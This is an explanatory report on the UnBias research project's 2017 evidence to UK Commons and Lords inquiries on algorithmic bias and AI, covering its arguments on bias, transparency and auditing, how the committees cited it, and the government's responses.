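# UnBias evidence to UK parliamentary inquiries on algorithms and AI

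## What was UnBias, and which inquiries did it give evidence to?

UnBias was a British research project on bias in the algorithms behind online services such as search engines, news feeds and recommendation systems. It brought together researchers from the universities of Nottingham, Oxford and Edinburgh and began in September 2016 with a grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of science in the UK. In 2017 project members sent written evidence to two parliamentary inquiries, one by a House of Commons committee on algorithms in decision-making and one by a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence (AI). Both committees published their reports in the spring of 2018.

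### The project and its people

According to the UnBias project page of the University of Oxford Department of Computer Science, no algorithm is neutral, because the choices its builders make shape its output. Yet consumers often hear that an automated selection is fair simply because it uses data. The page gives the example of the controversy, still recent when the project began, over possible political bias in Facebook's Trending Topics. Almost all the attention went to the human editors, although algorithms did at least 95% of the selecting.

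The UnBias researchers wanted to focus on what they called non-operationally-justified bias, a preference that the system's task does not need and that often nobody intended or noticed. They were particularly interested in users aged 13 to 17. The Commons submission, Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Algorithms in decision-making*, which Parliament published as ALG0049, places the grant in a funding programme on trust, identity, privacy and security.

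The Nottingham team ran "Youth Juries" to hear from teenagers. According to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *UnBias*, a later update on the project, young people debated algorithmic bias and then recommended changes that would make the internet more suitable for their age. Derek McAuley, who led the project, had already used the method before UnBias. McAuley (2016), in *Children and the Internet inquiry*, classed it as a form of vignette method, in which people respond to short described situations rather than abstract questions. A jury like this can show what teenagers want after discussing a problem, but it can't show how common a view is among British teenagers, and it doesn't test any algorithm.

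Adults took part through stakeholder workshops, where academics, teachers, charities and small companies discussed case studies. The project's publications page, *Evidence to UK Parliament inquiries*, dates the first workshop to 3 February 2017 and the second to 19 June. The researchers also planned to write a "fairness toolkit" with young people and other stakeholders. It was to contain teaching materials for young people and resources to make online companies more aware of young users' concerns and rights.

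When UnBias submitted its Commons evidence in April 2017, most of this work was unfinished. The project was about seven months old, the draft report on the first workshop was days old, and the toolkit was still a plan. UnBias presented its summary report on 1 October 2018, months after both committees had reported. Parliament therefore received early results from the juries and one workshop, along with the researchers' own positions.

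Six people signed ALG0049. McAuley was the principal investigator of UnBias and director of Horizon, a Nottingham institute for research on digital technology. Ansgar Koene and Elvira Perez Vallejos were senior research fellows at Horizon and co-investigators on the project. Marina Jirotka, Helena Webb and Menisha Patel belonged to the Human Centred Computing group at Oxford, and Jirotka and Webb were also co-investigators. Nobody from Edinburgh signed. Koene alone wrote the Lords submission, and he chaired IEEE P7003, the engineering body IEEE's project to write a standard on algorithmic bias.

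### How a select committee works

A select committee is a group of members of one House of Parliament who investigate a subject and publish a report with recommendations. Some are permanent, including the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, whose job was to examine the work of the Government Office for Science. Its report *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018) lists eleven MPs from four parties, with the Liberal Democrat Norman Lamb as chair. The House of Lords appointed its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017 to consider a single subject, the economic, ethical and social implications of AI, according to the committee's report *AI in the UK* (2018).

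An inquiry usually opens with a list of questions and a deadline. Anyone may answer in writing, and Parliament publishes the answers online, each under its own number. The number proves little more than that the committee received the document. Written evidence is plentiful, and the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence put 200 items online at once on 11 October 2017, according to AI Business' *UK House of Lords AI Committee Releases Massive Bank of Statements* (2017). Oral evidence is by invitation, and members can question a witness about a weak point, which they can't do with a document. The Lords committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* records the rules that its chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, read out at the start of every session. Sessions are public and webcast live, and witnesses get a transcript to check and may send in more written evidence afterwards.

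The government has two months to respond to a Commons report, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's summary page, *How should the Government ensure responsible use of algorithms?* It does not have to agree with the report. In 2016 the committee recommended a "Council of Data Ethics", and ministers agreed to create one. More than two years after that recommendation, they were only just setting up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an advisory body with a similar purpose. Later in 2016 the committee also asked for a standing Commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science. The government did not agree, replying that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already working on the matter. The two academies' report then covered data protection principles but, the committee complained, did not tackle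 algorithms more generally.

### The Commons inquiry

Stephanie Mathisen of Sense about Science, a charity that campaigns for the proper use of evidence, suggested the algorithms inquiry when the committee asked the public for topics under the name "My Science Inquiry". Mathisen asked how far algorithms worsen or reduce bias, and argued that people needed to be able to challenge, understand and regulate the decisions algorithms make. Nine people pitched ideas to the MPs in person, in a format that PublicTechnology's *MPs to investigate the use of algorithms in decision-making* compared to the television show Dragons' Den. The committee chose three pitches and took algorithms first.

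It opened the inquiry on 28 February 2017. The inquiry ended when MPs voted on 19 April for an early general election, according to *The Debate about Algorithms* from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications (IMA), which had also submitted evidence.

UnBias's publications page dates ALG0049 26 April, a week after the vote, while the document is dated only "April 2017". 26 April is most likely the day Parliament published it. The same page dates Koene's Lords evidence 11 October, the day the Lords committee released its 200 items, though Koene's own date for it was a month earlier.

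The election took place on 8 June, and the new committee decided to continue the inquiry. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2017) dates the new round from 13 September, and Crick (2017), in *Commons Select Committee inquiry*, gave the deadline for submissions as 20 October. The MPs kept the 47 submissions from the first round, including ALG0049, and received 31 more, for the total of 78 given in their report. Otherwise, the UnBias researchers might have had to start again, because the committee they had written for no longer existed.

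In October the committee held a private introductory seminar with speakers from the Alan Turing Institute, Facebook and the software company SAP. It then heard 21 witnesses on four days between 14 November 2017 and 23 January 2018, and published its report on 23 May 2018. Two days later the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, began to apply.

### The Lords inquiry and the witness lists

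Koene wrote to the Lords committee in September 2017, between the two rounds of Commons evidence. The submission, *Written evidence (AIC0208)* (Koene, 2017), is dated 9 September at the top and 10 September at the end. It is in Koene's name alone but describes the UnBias workshops and the IEEE work as its background. Koene also offered to give oral evidence in the opening paragraph.

The committee seems not to have taken up the offer. The contents list of the oral evidence names no member of UnBias, but it includes some organisations without naming their speakers. One is the IEEE Standards Association, which appeared in the same session as the roboticist Alan Winfield. Koene chaired an IEEE working group, so he could have spoken for it. However, UnBias' *Parliamentary Evidence* credits him with written evidence to the Lords AI inquiry and mentions no oral evidence. Its entry on another inquiry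 records that McAuley gave evidence in person, so UnBias would probably have reported an appearance by Koene too.

UnBias clearly gave no oral evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry. The committee published the names of all 21 witnesses, and none belonged to UnBias. Sandra Wachter, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, did appear, but had no part in ALG0049. UnBias therefore relied on written evidence in both inquiries.

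The Lords committee published its report on 16 April 2018, five weeks before the Commons committee published its own. The Commons committee wrote that it had taken the Lords' relevant conclusions into account. The government responded to the Lords on 28 June, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

### A second submission from Nottingham

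The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee lists 31 submissions to its resumed inquiry, including one from the "University of Nottingham" (ADM0018) with no author listed. It might be a follow-up by the UnBias team, since many others submitted evidence twice, including the Royal Society, University College London and the IMA.

But the evidence that ADM0018 came from UnBias is thin, and some of it suggests otherwise. Parliament listed ALG0049 under Nottingham and Oxford together, and ADM0018 under Nottingham alone. The UnBias page records four submissions to parliamentary inquiries, and ADM0018 is not among them, even though the page runs into 2019. Other people at Nottingham might also have written to MPs about algorithms. Who wrote ADM0018 and what it says could not be established, so neither it nor any use the Commons report made of it counts here as UnBias evidence.

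### Other inquiries

UnBias members also dealt with Parliament outside these two inquiries. They first did so in 2016, when the Lords Communications Committee was examining children and the internet. Perez Vallejos, Koene and McAuley wrote the evidence, and McAuley answered questions in person on 11 October. When Baroness Kidron asked what more radical things industry could do, McAuley replied, "Stop trying to monetise every piece of data."

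The people behind this evidence were members of the UnBias team, as UnBias (2017) later reported, but the research came from CaSMa, an earlier Nottingham project on social media research. CaSMa's *Submission to House of Lords inquiry on "Children and the Internet"* (2016) shows that the written evidence was submitted at the end of August 2016, before UnBias had started. It drew on CaSMa's Youth Juries. CaSMa also had a different funder, the Economic and Social Research Council.

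Jirotka had a different role in the same inquiry. She and Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics were its two specialist advisers, experts who help a committee with its work instead of giving evidence to it. The committee's chairman thanked them both in a debate on 7 November 2017, recorded as the House of Lords' *Growing up with the Internet (Communications Committee Report)* (2017). An adviser works much more closely with a committee than someone who sends in one of dozens of submissions. But Jirotka advised the Communications Committee, which reported in March 2017, and her role there is not evidence of how the two later committees treated UnBias.

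Koene also sent evidence (FNW0116) to the "Fake News" inquiry of the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee. The UnBias page dates it 19 April 2017, the day MPs voted to hold an early general election. McAuley, Koene, Perez Vallejos and four colleagues later wrote to the Science and Technology Committee again, about the effects of social media and screen use on young people's health. The page dates that submission (SMH0131) 24 April 2018, a month before the committee published its report on algorithms.

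## What did the submissions argue and recommend?

Horizon Digital Economy Research's evidence to the Commons, ALG0049, has 22 numbered paragraphs, most of which answer the committee's questions. The UnBias researchers presented very little data and argued mostly from general reasoning, one famous American case, and what they had heard from teenagers and at their first workshop. Koene reused most of the text for the Lords five months later.

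### Algorithms that only advise

In paragraph 4, the researchers asked MPs to consider not only decisions that software makes alone but also those that a person formally makes under an algorithm's influence, such as when a judge is shown a risk score. In paragraph 20, they noted that the GDPR's right to challenge an algorithmic decision covers only fully automated decisions that significantly affect the person. On that reading, the right does not cover a loan refusal by an officer who has looked at a score. The researchers did not connect the two points, although paragraph 4 suggests how much the GDPR right leaves out.

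Their example was a "sentencing support algorithm" used in some US courts, which they said "was shown to be biased". This was COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Koene's version for the Lords cites *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

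Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, so a score meant much the same for both groups.

Both sides can be right. For example, a tool might assess two groups of 100 people, where 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. It flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 60% of those flagged in each group reoffend. Its flags are therefore equally accurate for both groups. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend (40%), and only 8 of the 80 in the second (10%).

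So "was shown to be biased" is too strong unless the measure of bias is specified. ProPublica showed unequal error rates. Whether those make a tool unfair depends on which kind of equality matters more, which ALG0049 doesn't discuss. COMPAS is also a slightly awkward example for paragraph 4, because the error rates describe the scores, not how far the scores changed the sentences judges gave.

The researchers also claimed in the same paragraph that the risk of bias grows as algorithmic practices become more complex, because errors can occur and accumulate at more stages. They offered no study or example in support. The claim is plausible for errors in general, but an error is a bias only if it affects some people more than others, and errors at different stages can partly cancel out. More stages also mean more places to check. The Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project, which sent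 evidence to the same inquiry, treated the stages of a decision as opportunities to prevent discrimination. Complexity probably does make bias harder to find, which is a different claim that the researchers argued better later on.

### Which biases does the task need?

Any system that ranks people will favour some of them. In paragraph 6, the researchers therefore distinguished operationally justified bias, which is part of the task, from non-operationally-justified bias, which the task doesn't need. Their example of justified bias was a medical system that prioritises frail patients.

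Suppose a hospital has one free place on a programme of extra care. One patient has diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease but rarely manages to see a doctor, and cost the health system £2,000 last year. Another is in fairly good health but had a knee operation and cost £9,000. A tool that ranks patients by medical need would give the place to the first patient, but one that ranks them by past spending would give it to the second, even though the programme is meant to favour sicker people.

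Something similar had happened in the United States. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial tool that used predicted cost as a stand-in for need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score, even though the tool did not use race as an input. Among the patients the tool selected automatically, removing the disparity would have raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study came out two years after ALG0049 and describes the tool as it was then, but it illustrates well how a bias can go unnoticed until someone checks for it.

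One weakness of the definition is that it leaves open who decides what the task is. If an insurer says the task is to predict next year's bills, then the task requires ranking people by spending, and the bias counts as operationally justified. The distinction works well once everyone has agreed on the task, but it doesn't help them reach that agreement, and the organisation running the system has an obvious interest in how the task is defined.

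British equality law has a stricter test, which ALG0049 does not mention. Under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010, a rule that applies to everyone can still be indirect discrimination if it disadvantages people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Whoever applies the rule must show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". A court can reject the aim, or accept the aim but reject the method. Predicting costs might well be a legitimate aim for an insurer. Using those predictions to decide who gets care would be harder to defend if a direct measure of health was available.

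Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth (2018) later dealt with part of the problem in *IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* by using two terms where ALG0049 had used one. They called a bias "unjustified" if nobody gives an operational justification for it, and "inappropriate" if it is legally or morally unacceptable where the system is used. The insurer's ranking could then be justified and still inappropriate. However, "justified" now seems to require only that somebody has given a reason.

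In paragraph 7 the researchers called completely unbiased algorithms an unrealistic aim because they are difficult, and sometimes impossible, to build. The COMPAS dispute supports this claim more strongly than they acknowledged. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that predicts imperfectly can't make its flags equally reliable for both groups and also give both groups the same rates of false positives and false negatives, so someone has to choose which matters more. The researchers wanted good practice to rest on rigorous research into people's experiences and a balanced view of what different stakeholders need. They did not say what should happen when those needs conflict, as a defendant's and a future victim's easily could.

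### Transparency and the power to challenge

The researchers most wanted meaningful transparency, which means openness that everyone affected by a system can understand and use (paragraphs 9 to 11). Publishing source code would not achieve this, since few people can read it. They proposed asking the people affected what they would need to know, but admitted that the answers would probably differ. They also wanted people to have some power to challenge both the outcome and the process that led to it.

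Paragraphs 12 and 13 explain why this is technically hard. In principle, one can trace an algorithm's decision step by step. But a system may use thousands of facts about each person, called dimensions, and a complete list of its calculations doesn't show which facts mattered. Compressing the many dimensions into a few often helps. The researchers warned that analysts might have to do this case by case, because the unusual cases are important too. People are presumably also most likely to dispute those cases.

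The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, though. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017), an American law article that the researchers cited for other reasons, contrasts two chess programs. Deep Blue judged positions by more than 8,000 features, but people had chosen and weighted most of them by hand, so its makers knew why they were there. Giraffe, a later program, worked out its own features by playing against itself. A system that learns this way can be hard for even its builders to explain.

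The researchers argued in paragraph 13 that when a system learns from examples, its behaviour depends on the training data as well as the code, so an inspector needs both. But companies increasingly buy algorithms in ready-made packages or use them through cloud services, then train the same algorithm on different data for different purposes. As a result, the researchers wrote, there is "no one point at which the code and data are viewed together".

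This is perhaps the most useful technical observation in ALG0049. The supplier can truthfully say that its code contains nothing discriminatory, and the customer can say that it only supplied its own records, but neither has examined the combination. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS evidence on the use of algorithms in decision making* (2017), written in the same month, added that without the training data it may be impossible to reproduce how a decision was reached, and therefore impossible for the person affected to contest it.

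### Auditing in confidence

The researchers argued in paragraph 15 that meaningful transparency does not require publishing copyrighted code or data, in answer to companies' usual objection that openness would give away their trade secrets. They reported a "recurring suggestion" among researchers that a neutral or government-associated body could have experts examine and certify algorithmic systems. The experts would sign non-disclosure agreements to protect both the company's property and individuals' data.

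They pointed MPs to Tutt's article for the detailed case, but Tutt's own proposal was much tougher. The FDA in the title is the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. Tutt proposed a federal agency with similar power over certain complex and dangerous algorithms. Developers would have to show that a product was safe and effective for its intended use before selling it. A self-driving system, for example, might have to match the safety record of ordinary cars in 2012 by having fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. The agency could also approve a system for motorways only and penalise other uses.

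Tutt's article places certification by outside bodies, which would protect trade secrets, at the "lighter end" of a range of disclosure rules. At the heavier end, the agency could force companies to reveal technical details. An MP who read only ALG0049 would have thought Tutt advocated confidential audits, and would not have learned that his main proposal was to let the agency keep products off the market.

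The analogy with medicines also weakens the case for meaningful transparency. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they do. Tutt expected the same of important algorithms, where testing could establish safety even if nobody could fully explain the system. That may protect the public quite well, but it gives a rejected job applicant no basis for contesting the decision. Tutt suggested a possible standard for hiring tools, under which the pool of favoured applicants must not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%. ALG0049 contains no comparable figure that Parliament could have debated.

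Later critics have objected to the idea for opposite reasons. The AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns of "check-box certification" and of companies capturing their regulator, while R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* opposes licensing itself. The first worry also applies to the milder British version, perhaps more strongly, since outsiders can't easily tell a careful confidential audit from a lazy one. There is also a practical problem, because an auditor who visits only the software company will miss half the system if the code and training data are never in one place. The researchers had explained this two paragraphs earlier but did not say whose premises the auditor should visit.

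The UnBias researchers cautioned against implying that commercial interests outrank people's right to information about themselves (paragraph 18). They suggested that some visibility might help even without disclosure of the code, in the way that food producers tell shoppers about their products (paragraph 16). They recommended talking to industry about its genuine concerns, but added that companies already accept compulsory openness in areas such as financial audit and health and safety (paragraph 17). They also asked what part patents might play in transparency, since inventors disclose their inventions in return for legal protection. They left the question open because the rules on software patents vary so much around the world (paragraph 19).

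### What did they actually recommend?

In ALG0049, the researchers endorsed some positions as their own and passed on others as suggestions from colleagues or workshop participants. The submission's most concrete idea is an algorithm auditor, but its wording stops short of calling for one.

| Proposal | Paragraph | How firmly they put it |
|---|---|---|
| Base good practice on research and many stakeholders' views | 7 | Recommended |
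| Make systems understandable to everyone they affect | 9–10 | Recommended, called "essential" |
| Let people challenge decisions | 11, 21 | Recommended |
| Examine training data as well as code | 13 | Recommended |
| Confidential audit by a neutral body | 15 | Reported as a recurring suggestion |
| Show parts of a system's design, as with food | 16 | "May still be useful" |
| Don't assume that commercial interests come first | 18 | Recommended |
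| Use patents to encourage disclosure | 19 | Raised as a question |
| An expert auditor or ombudsman to settle disputes | 21 | Reported from stakeholder discussions |
| Industry standards and certificates | 21 | Reported as a further suggestion |

Paragraph 21 comes closest to a policy programme. In it, the researchers wrote that transparency alone would not solve the problems and that regulatory oversight had to include responsibility and accountability, so that people could understand a decision and challenge it if they thought it unfair. But they named no regulator and proposed no law or budget. They explicitly stated the project's position, which was that open dialogue between stakeholders was an important step. This was honest for a project seven months old, but it left MPs to work out most of the policy themselves.

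### What Koene added for the Lords

Much of Koene's evidence, AIC0208, repeats ALG0049 with "AI" in place of "algorithms", including the distinction between the two kinds of bias, the passage on training data and the citation of Tutt. ALG0049 mentioned the auditing body in an answer about copyright and commercial sensitivity, whereas AIC0208 mentions it at the start of the answer on whether government should regulate AI. There it looks more like a proposal, although Koene still called it a recurring suggestion. AIC0208 has no counterpart to paragraph 21 of ALG0049, so it omits the ombudsman and the statement that transparency alone was not enough. Koene kept the demand that people should be able to challenge decisions.

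The Lords had asked broader questions, and most of the new material answers them. Koene said that AI benefits online platforms that hold a lot of data and, among consumers, people who resemble the mostly white, male and upper-middle-class developers. Koene argued that developers unintentionally tune systems to their own needs, and gave the example of Joy Buolamwini, a Black researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had to put on a white mask because face-detection software often missed her face. Her case shows that a product can work worse for some people, but not that the developers' background was the cause, since the choice of training photographs could have the same effect. When the Lords asked what to do about the data monopolies of large companies, Koene answered "No comment", which is surprising because Koene had named platforms with a lot of data among those who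 gain from AI.

Koene expected rapid automation of clerical and service work that consists of matching patterns or sorting things into categories, such as human resources administration. Work whose output did not resemble sorting seemed much less likely to be automated with the methods of the time.

Koene also predicted that the AI market would keep growing for about five years, by which time developers would have built most of the straightforward applications. After that, progress would probably depend less on additional data and processing power and more on new theory, possibly from the mathematics of complex systems, computational social science or even consciousness research.

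The first part held up, but the second mostly did not. The five years ended in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and much of the progress since has come from training larger models on more data with more computing power. These models are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in June 2017, three months before Koene wrote. New training methods have also mattered a great deal, so Koene was right that scale alone would not be enough, but those methods did not come from the sciences on the list. The jobs forecast proved partly wrong for a related reason. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text from a fixed set, so a lot of writing and programming turned out to resemble sorting.

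### The promised standard

In paragraph 8 of ALG0049, the researchers told MPs that IEEE P7003, a standard Koene's working group was already writing, would provide "certification oriented methodologies" for finding and reducing non-operationally-justified bias. The standard would contain benchmarking procedures, criteria for choosing the data on which developers test a system, and guidelines for communicating what the system is suitable for. Anyone who used a system beyond those limits would lose the certification. Koene also wrote in Technology and Society in 2017 that certification would let developers show users and regulators that they had followed up-to-date best practice.

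Koene and colleagues described how this might work for an online shop building a recommendation system. Early on, the developers would list the likely customer groups and consider whether any, such as people with visual impairments, needed special attention. They would then check that their test data represented every group well enough. They would also write down why each criterion for recommending a product was relevant and acceptable, so that the shop would have its reasons on file if a customer or regulator later complained.

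The paper estimated that a standard takes about two and a half to three years from proposal to publication, but P7003 took nearly eight. The AI Standards Hub's *Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (2024) dates the project to 17 February 2017, and IEEE (2025) published the resulting standard, IEEE 7003-2024, on 24 January 2025. It is free to download.

The standard centres on a "bias profile", a record that an organisation keeps from the first design of a system until its retirement. According to DLA Piper's *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025), the organisation should identify who influences the system and whom it affects, assess the risks to each group, and check that the data represent these groups. It should keep monitoring the system after launch, because the data and the relationships in them can change, and it should tell users the system's purpose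 and limits. In the hospital example, the developers would have to record that they had chosen spending as the measure of need, and why. This would not stop them from using spending, but a reviewer would know to examine that choice.

The working group's summary, published by IEEE, refers to "optimizing productive bias" and mitigating harmful bias. This rewords the distinction in ALG0049 and still does not specify for whom a bias is productive.

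The promise of certification has been kept less fully. IEEE's statement of purpose still describes the processes as "certification-oriented", so an assessor could use the standard as a basis for checking a company's work. But the standard is a set of methods, and IEEE sells certification through a separate programme called CertifAIEd. IEEE lists algorithmic bias among the programme's subjects and issued separate bias criteria for it (IEEE, 2022) before the standard was finished. Vienna was the first city to earn the programme's mark. IEEE's summary of the published standard includes the test-data criteria and the limits on use, but not benchmarking, which was the first item promised to MPs.

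## How did the committees use the evidence, and how did the government respond?

Both committees quoted the UnBias researchers mainly on how bias gets into algorithms, and much less on what Parliament should do about it. The Commons committee cited ALG0049 four times in a report with more than 240 footnotes, and the Lords committee used Koene's evidence at least twice. The government accepted many of the committees' general aims but avoided most of the specific duties they wanted it to take on.

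### Four citations in the Commons report

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee first quoted ALG0049 in paragraph 34 of its report, for the claim that the risk of bias grows as algorithms become more complex. The quotation opens a passage on how discrimination can enter a system, for instance through unsuitable training data or an unrepresentative team of developers. The MPs added no evidence for this claim, which was one of the weaker ones in the submission.

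The MPs chose better in paragraph 36, where they quoted the observation that nobody sees the code and the training data together when companies reuse packaged software. They added a point from the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project that developers who buy data from brokers often can't find out how the brokers obtained it. A bias could therefore start in untraceable data and appear only when that data is combined with code, a combination nobody has examined. But the MPs' conclusions on bias mention incomplete and unrepresentative data, not the separation of code from data, and their recommendation on auditing doesn't include examining the two together.

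The other two citations are in paragraph 61, on trade secrets and copyright. The MPs reported that academics at Oxford and Nottingham had questioned how patents could balance the interests of inventors and society in the age of machine learning. The researchers had asked, more narrowly, what role patents might play in transparency.

The last citation contains a misquotation. The committee quoted witnesses as warning against "letting commercial interests supersede the rights of people" who want to know what information others hold about them. Horizon Digital Economy Research had warned MPs not to "give the impression that commercial interests supersede the rights of people". Koene repeated the original wording, including "impression", to the Lords five months later, so the committee most likely made the change. Its staff seem to have edited quotations fairly freely, since Parliament's web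 version of paragraph 34 also changes the researchers' "there are" to "there is".

The new wording changes a warning about how people talk about the issue into one about the outcome. It makes the researchers sound slightly firmer than they were but doesn't reverse their meaning, since they also cautioned in their next sentence against assuming that industry's interests matter more than others.

All four passages come from one document, ALG0049, but the committee attributed them to "Oxford and Nottingham Universities", to the Horizon institute, to academics at the two universities and, for the misquoted line, to "others". Only the footnotes identify the document, and none of the passages mentions UnBias.

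### Similar ideas from other witnesses

None of the four citations draws on the Youth Juries, the researchers' most distinctive evidence, or on the distinction between bias that is operationally justified and bias that is not. The MPs did make a similar distinction, writing that algorithms have to favour some information over other information but that some forms of bias go beyond what is acceptable. They credited the first point to Louise Amoore, a professor at Durham University who had given oral evidence.

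The committee also discussed audits and certificates at some length in paragraphs 52 to 54 without citing ALG0049. It cited Google, the Oxford Internet Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and several others. The Centre for Intelligent Sensing suggested the most concrete method, in which an auditor would invent a set of people based on UK population data, run them through the system, then change one characteristic at a time and see whether the results changed.

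This has an advantage over the confidential inspection that UnBias described, because the auditor can test the combined effect of the code and training data without the company having to reveal either. But the test may miss a bias that works through a substitute for the characteristic. If an auditor changes only a person's recorded race, a system that relies on postcodes will give the same answer, even if the postcodes largely track race.

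University College London also went further than UnBias's submission, ALG0049, by asking MPs to strengthen the right to explanation and extend it to "semi-automated" decisions, in which a person acts on an algorithm's output. The committee was therefore right to credit University College London on this point. The committee also relied on other witnesses when it discussed the case for a watchdog and officials who rubber-stamp an algorithm's decision.

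In their report, the MPs mentioned that the IEEE had begun work on ethical and technical standards. The chair of one of the working groups had written to them about this work, but they cited an IEEE announcement and an American report on automated decisions instead.

Many people were making the same arguments in 2017, often with the same examples, so these overlaps don't show that the committee borrowed from UnBias without credit. The MPs told the story of the Black researcher whose face the software didn't recognise. Koene used that story in the Lords evidence, but it wasn't in ALG0049, and the MPs had heard it from Amoore. They took their account of biased risk scores in American courts from the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator.

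### The Commons recommendations

The committee gave much of the remaining work to the CDEI. Four of its recommendations deal with the same problems as the UnBias proposals.

| Commons recommendation | UnBias position | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The CDEI should evaluate codes, audits, certificates and ethics boards (56) | Reported suggestions of confidential audits and industry certificates | MPs left the choice of tools to the CDEI |
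| Government should by default publish explanations of algorithms that affect people's rights (66) | Openness that everyone affected can understand and use | MPs set a default, while UnBias wanted to ask people what they needed |
| The CDEI and the Information Commissioner should consider ways to challenge decisions and seek redress (67) | People should be able to challenge decisions, perhaps through an ombudsman | MPs asked for a review and proposed no ombudsman |
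| The CDEI should review how sector regulators oversee algorithms (97) | Reported a suggestion of an expert auditing system | MPs preferred to build on existing regulators |

Paragraph 66 is the closest match. The committee wanted explanations good enough for "a reasonable person" to challenge the decision, which fairly summarises what the researchers meant by meaningful transparency. A court or regulator could also apply this test, and ALG0049 had offered no such test. The committee's summary puts the recommendation more broadly, making transparency of the algorithms themselves the default whenever they affect the public. Someone who read only the summary would therefore think that MPs had asked for more disclosure than paragraph 66 supports.

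The two also differed on trade secrets. The confidential auditors described in ALG0049 would have seen everything. The MPs suggested using "data trusts", arrangements under which organisations share data on agreed terms, to release material with the sensitive parts removed. More people could then examine the material, but the missing parts might be the ones that explain a bias.

Besides these four recommendations, the committee asked the government to publish and maintain a list of the algorithms with significant impacts in central government and to appoint a minister to oversee them, neither of which UnBias had proposed.

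### Koene in the Lords report

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence used Koene's distinction between two kinds of bias, which the MPs had left out. Its report set out the distinction in paragraph 111, introducing it as "a similar point" to one made by the IEEE's witness, who had said that nobody is neutral. This shows that Koene was not the IEEE's witness at the oral hearing.

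The two points are less similar than the committee suggested. The IEEE witness said that people bring their preferences to whatever they build, while Koene wanted to separate the preferences a task needs from those it doesn't. Both views imply that a system free of all bias is unrealistic. But Koene's distinction depends on how the task is defined, and if nobody is neutral, neither is the person who defines it, so the witness's point reveals a weakness in the distinction. Koene's remark elsewhere in the same evidence, that developers unintentionally tune systems to their own needs and interests, is closer to what the witness said.

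The committee also used Koene's account of the planned IEEE standard on bias, in paragraph 116 and footnote 153. In paragraph 106, it named the IEEE among the bodies that the CDEI should consult on guidance about intelligible AI, probably more because of the IEEE's separate standard on transparency, whose working group Alan Winfield chaired, than because of Koene's standard.

The Lords were much stricter than Koene on intelligibility. They accepted that full technical transparency is difficult and often unhelpful, which fits Koene's view that companies need not publish their code. But they called it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions (paragraph 105). If deep neural networks could not yet do this, their use for some purposes might have to be delayed. Koene had asked for understandable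 systems and some power to challenge them, but had not suggested keeping any product off the market.

The Lords committee recommended a narrower kind of auditing than Koene had described. His audits would have covered whole systems, while paragraph 121 of the committee's report recommended a publicly funded competition to develop tools for testing training datasets, with applications by spring 2019. The difference matters for systems like the US health tool that predicted patients' costs. Even if its records had covered every group in the right proportions, the tool would still have disadvantaged Black patients, because its developers had designed it to predict spending. The Lords did want the tools to check whether a dataset would lead to prejudiced decisions, but that is hard to judge from the dataset before anyone has chosen what the system should predict.

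The committee also decided that AI-specific regulation was "not appropriate at this stage" and that existing regulators should each deal with AI in their own field. Koene had warned about the absence of effective regulation but had not asked for an AI law, so the decision was not quite a rejection of that evidence. However, it left little room for a single body to certify AI systems in every sector.

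### The government's two responses

The government replied to the Lords first, in June 2018. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) agreed that transparency was important, but warned that an "overemphasis" on it might deter development and that deep learning could make transparency prohibitively difficult. The health department objected most strongly, because many of the most important medical uses, including diagnosis, would rely on deep learning. It preferred to explain how much weight an algorithm gave to each input, or to use counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. For example, a rejected borrower might learn that they would have got the loan if their income had been £15,000 higher.

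A counterfactual like this is probably more useful to most people than the source code, and it meets part of UnBias's demand for openness that people can use. But it shows the borrower only how to get a different answer from the current system, not whether the bank should have been using that criterion.

Ministers acknowledged that training data can carry society's inequalities into automated decisions. They promised to work with the Alan Turing Institute and to make the AI workforce more diverse, but did not promise to fund the competition for auditing tools. They also pointed to people's right under the new Data Protection Act to challenge automated decisions. The safeguards they described covered decisions based solely on automated processing, so they did not apply to software that only advises a person.

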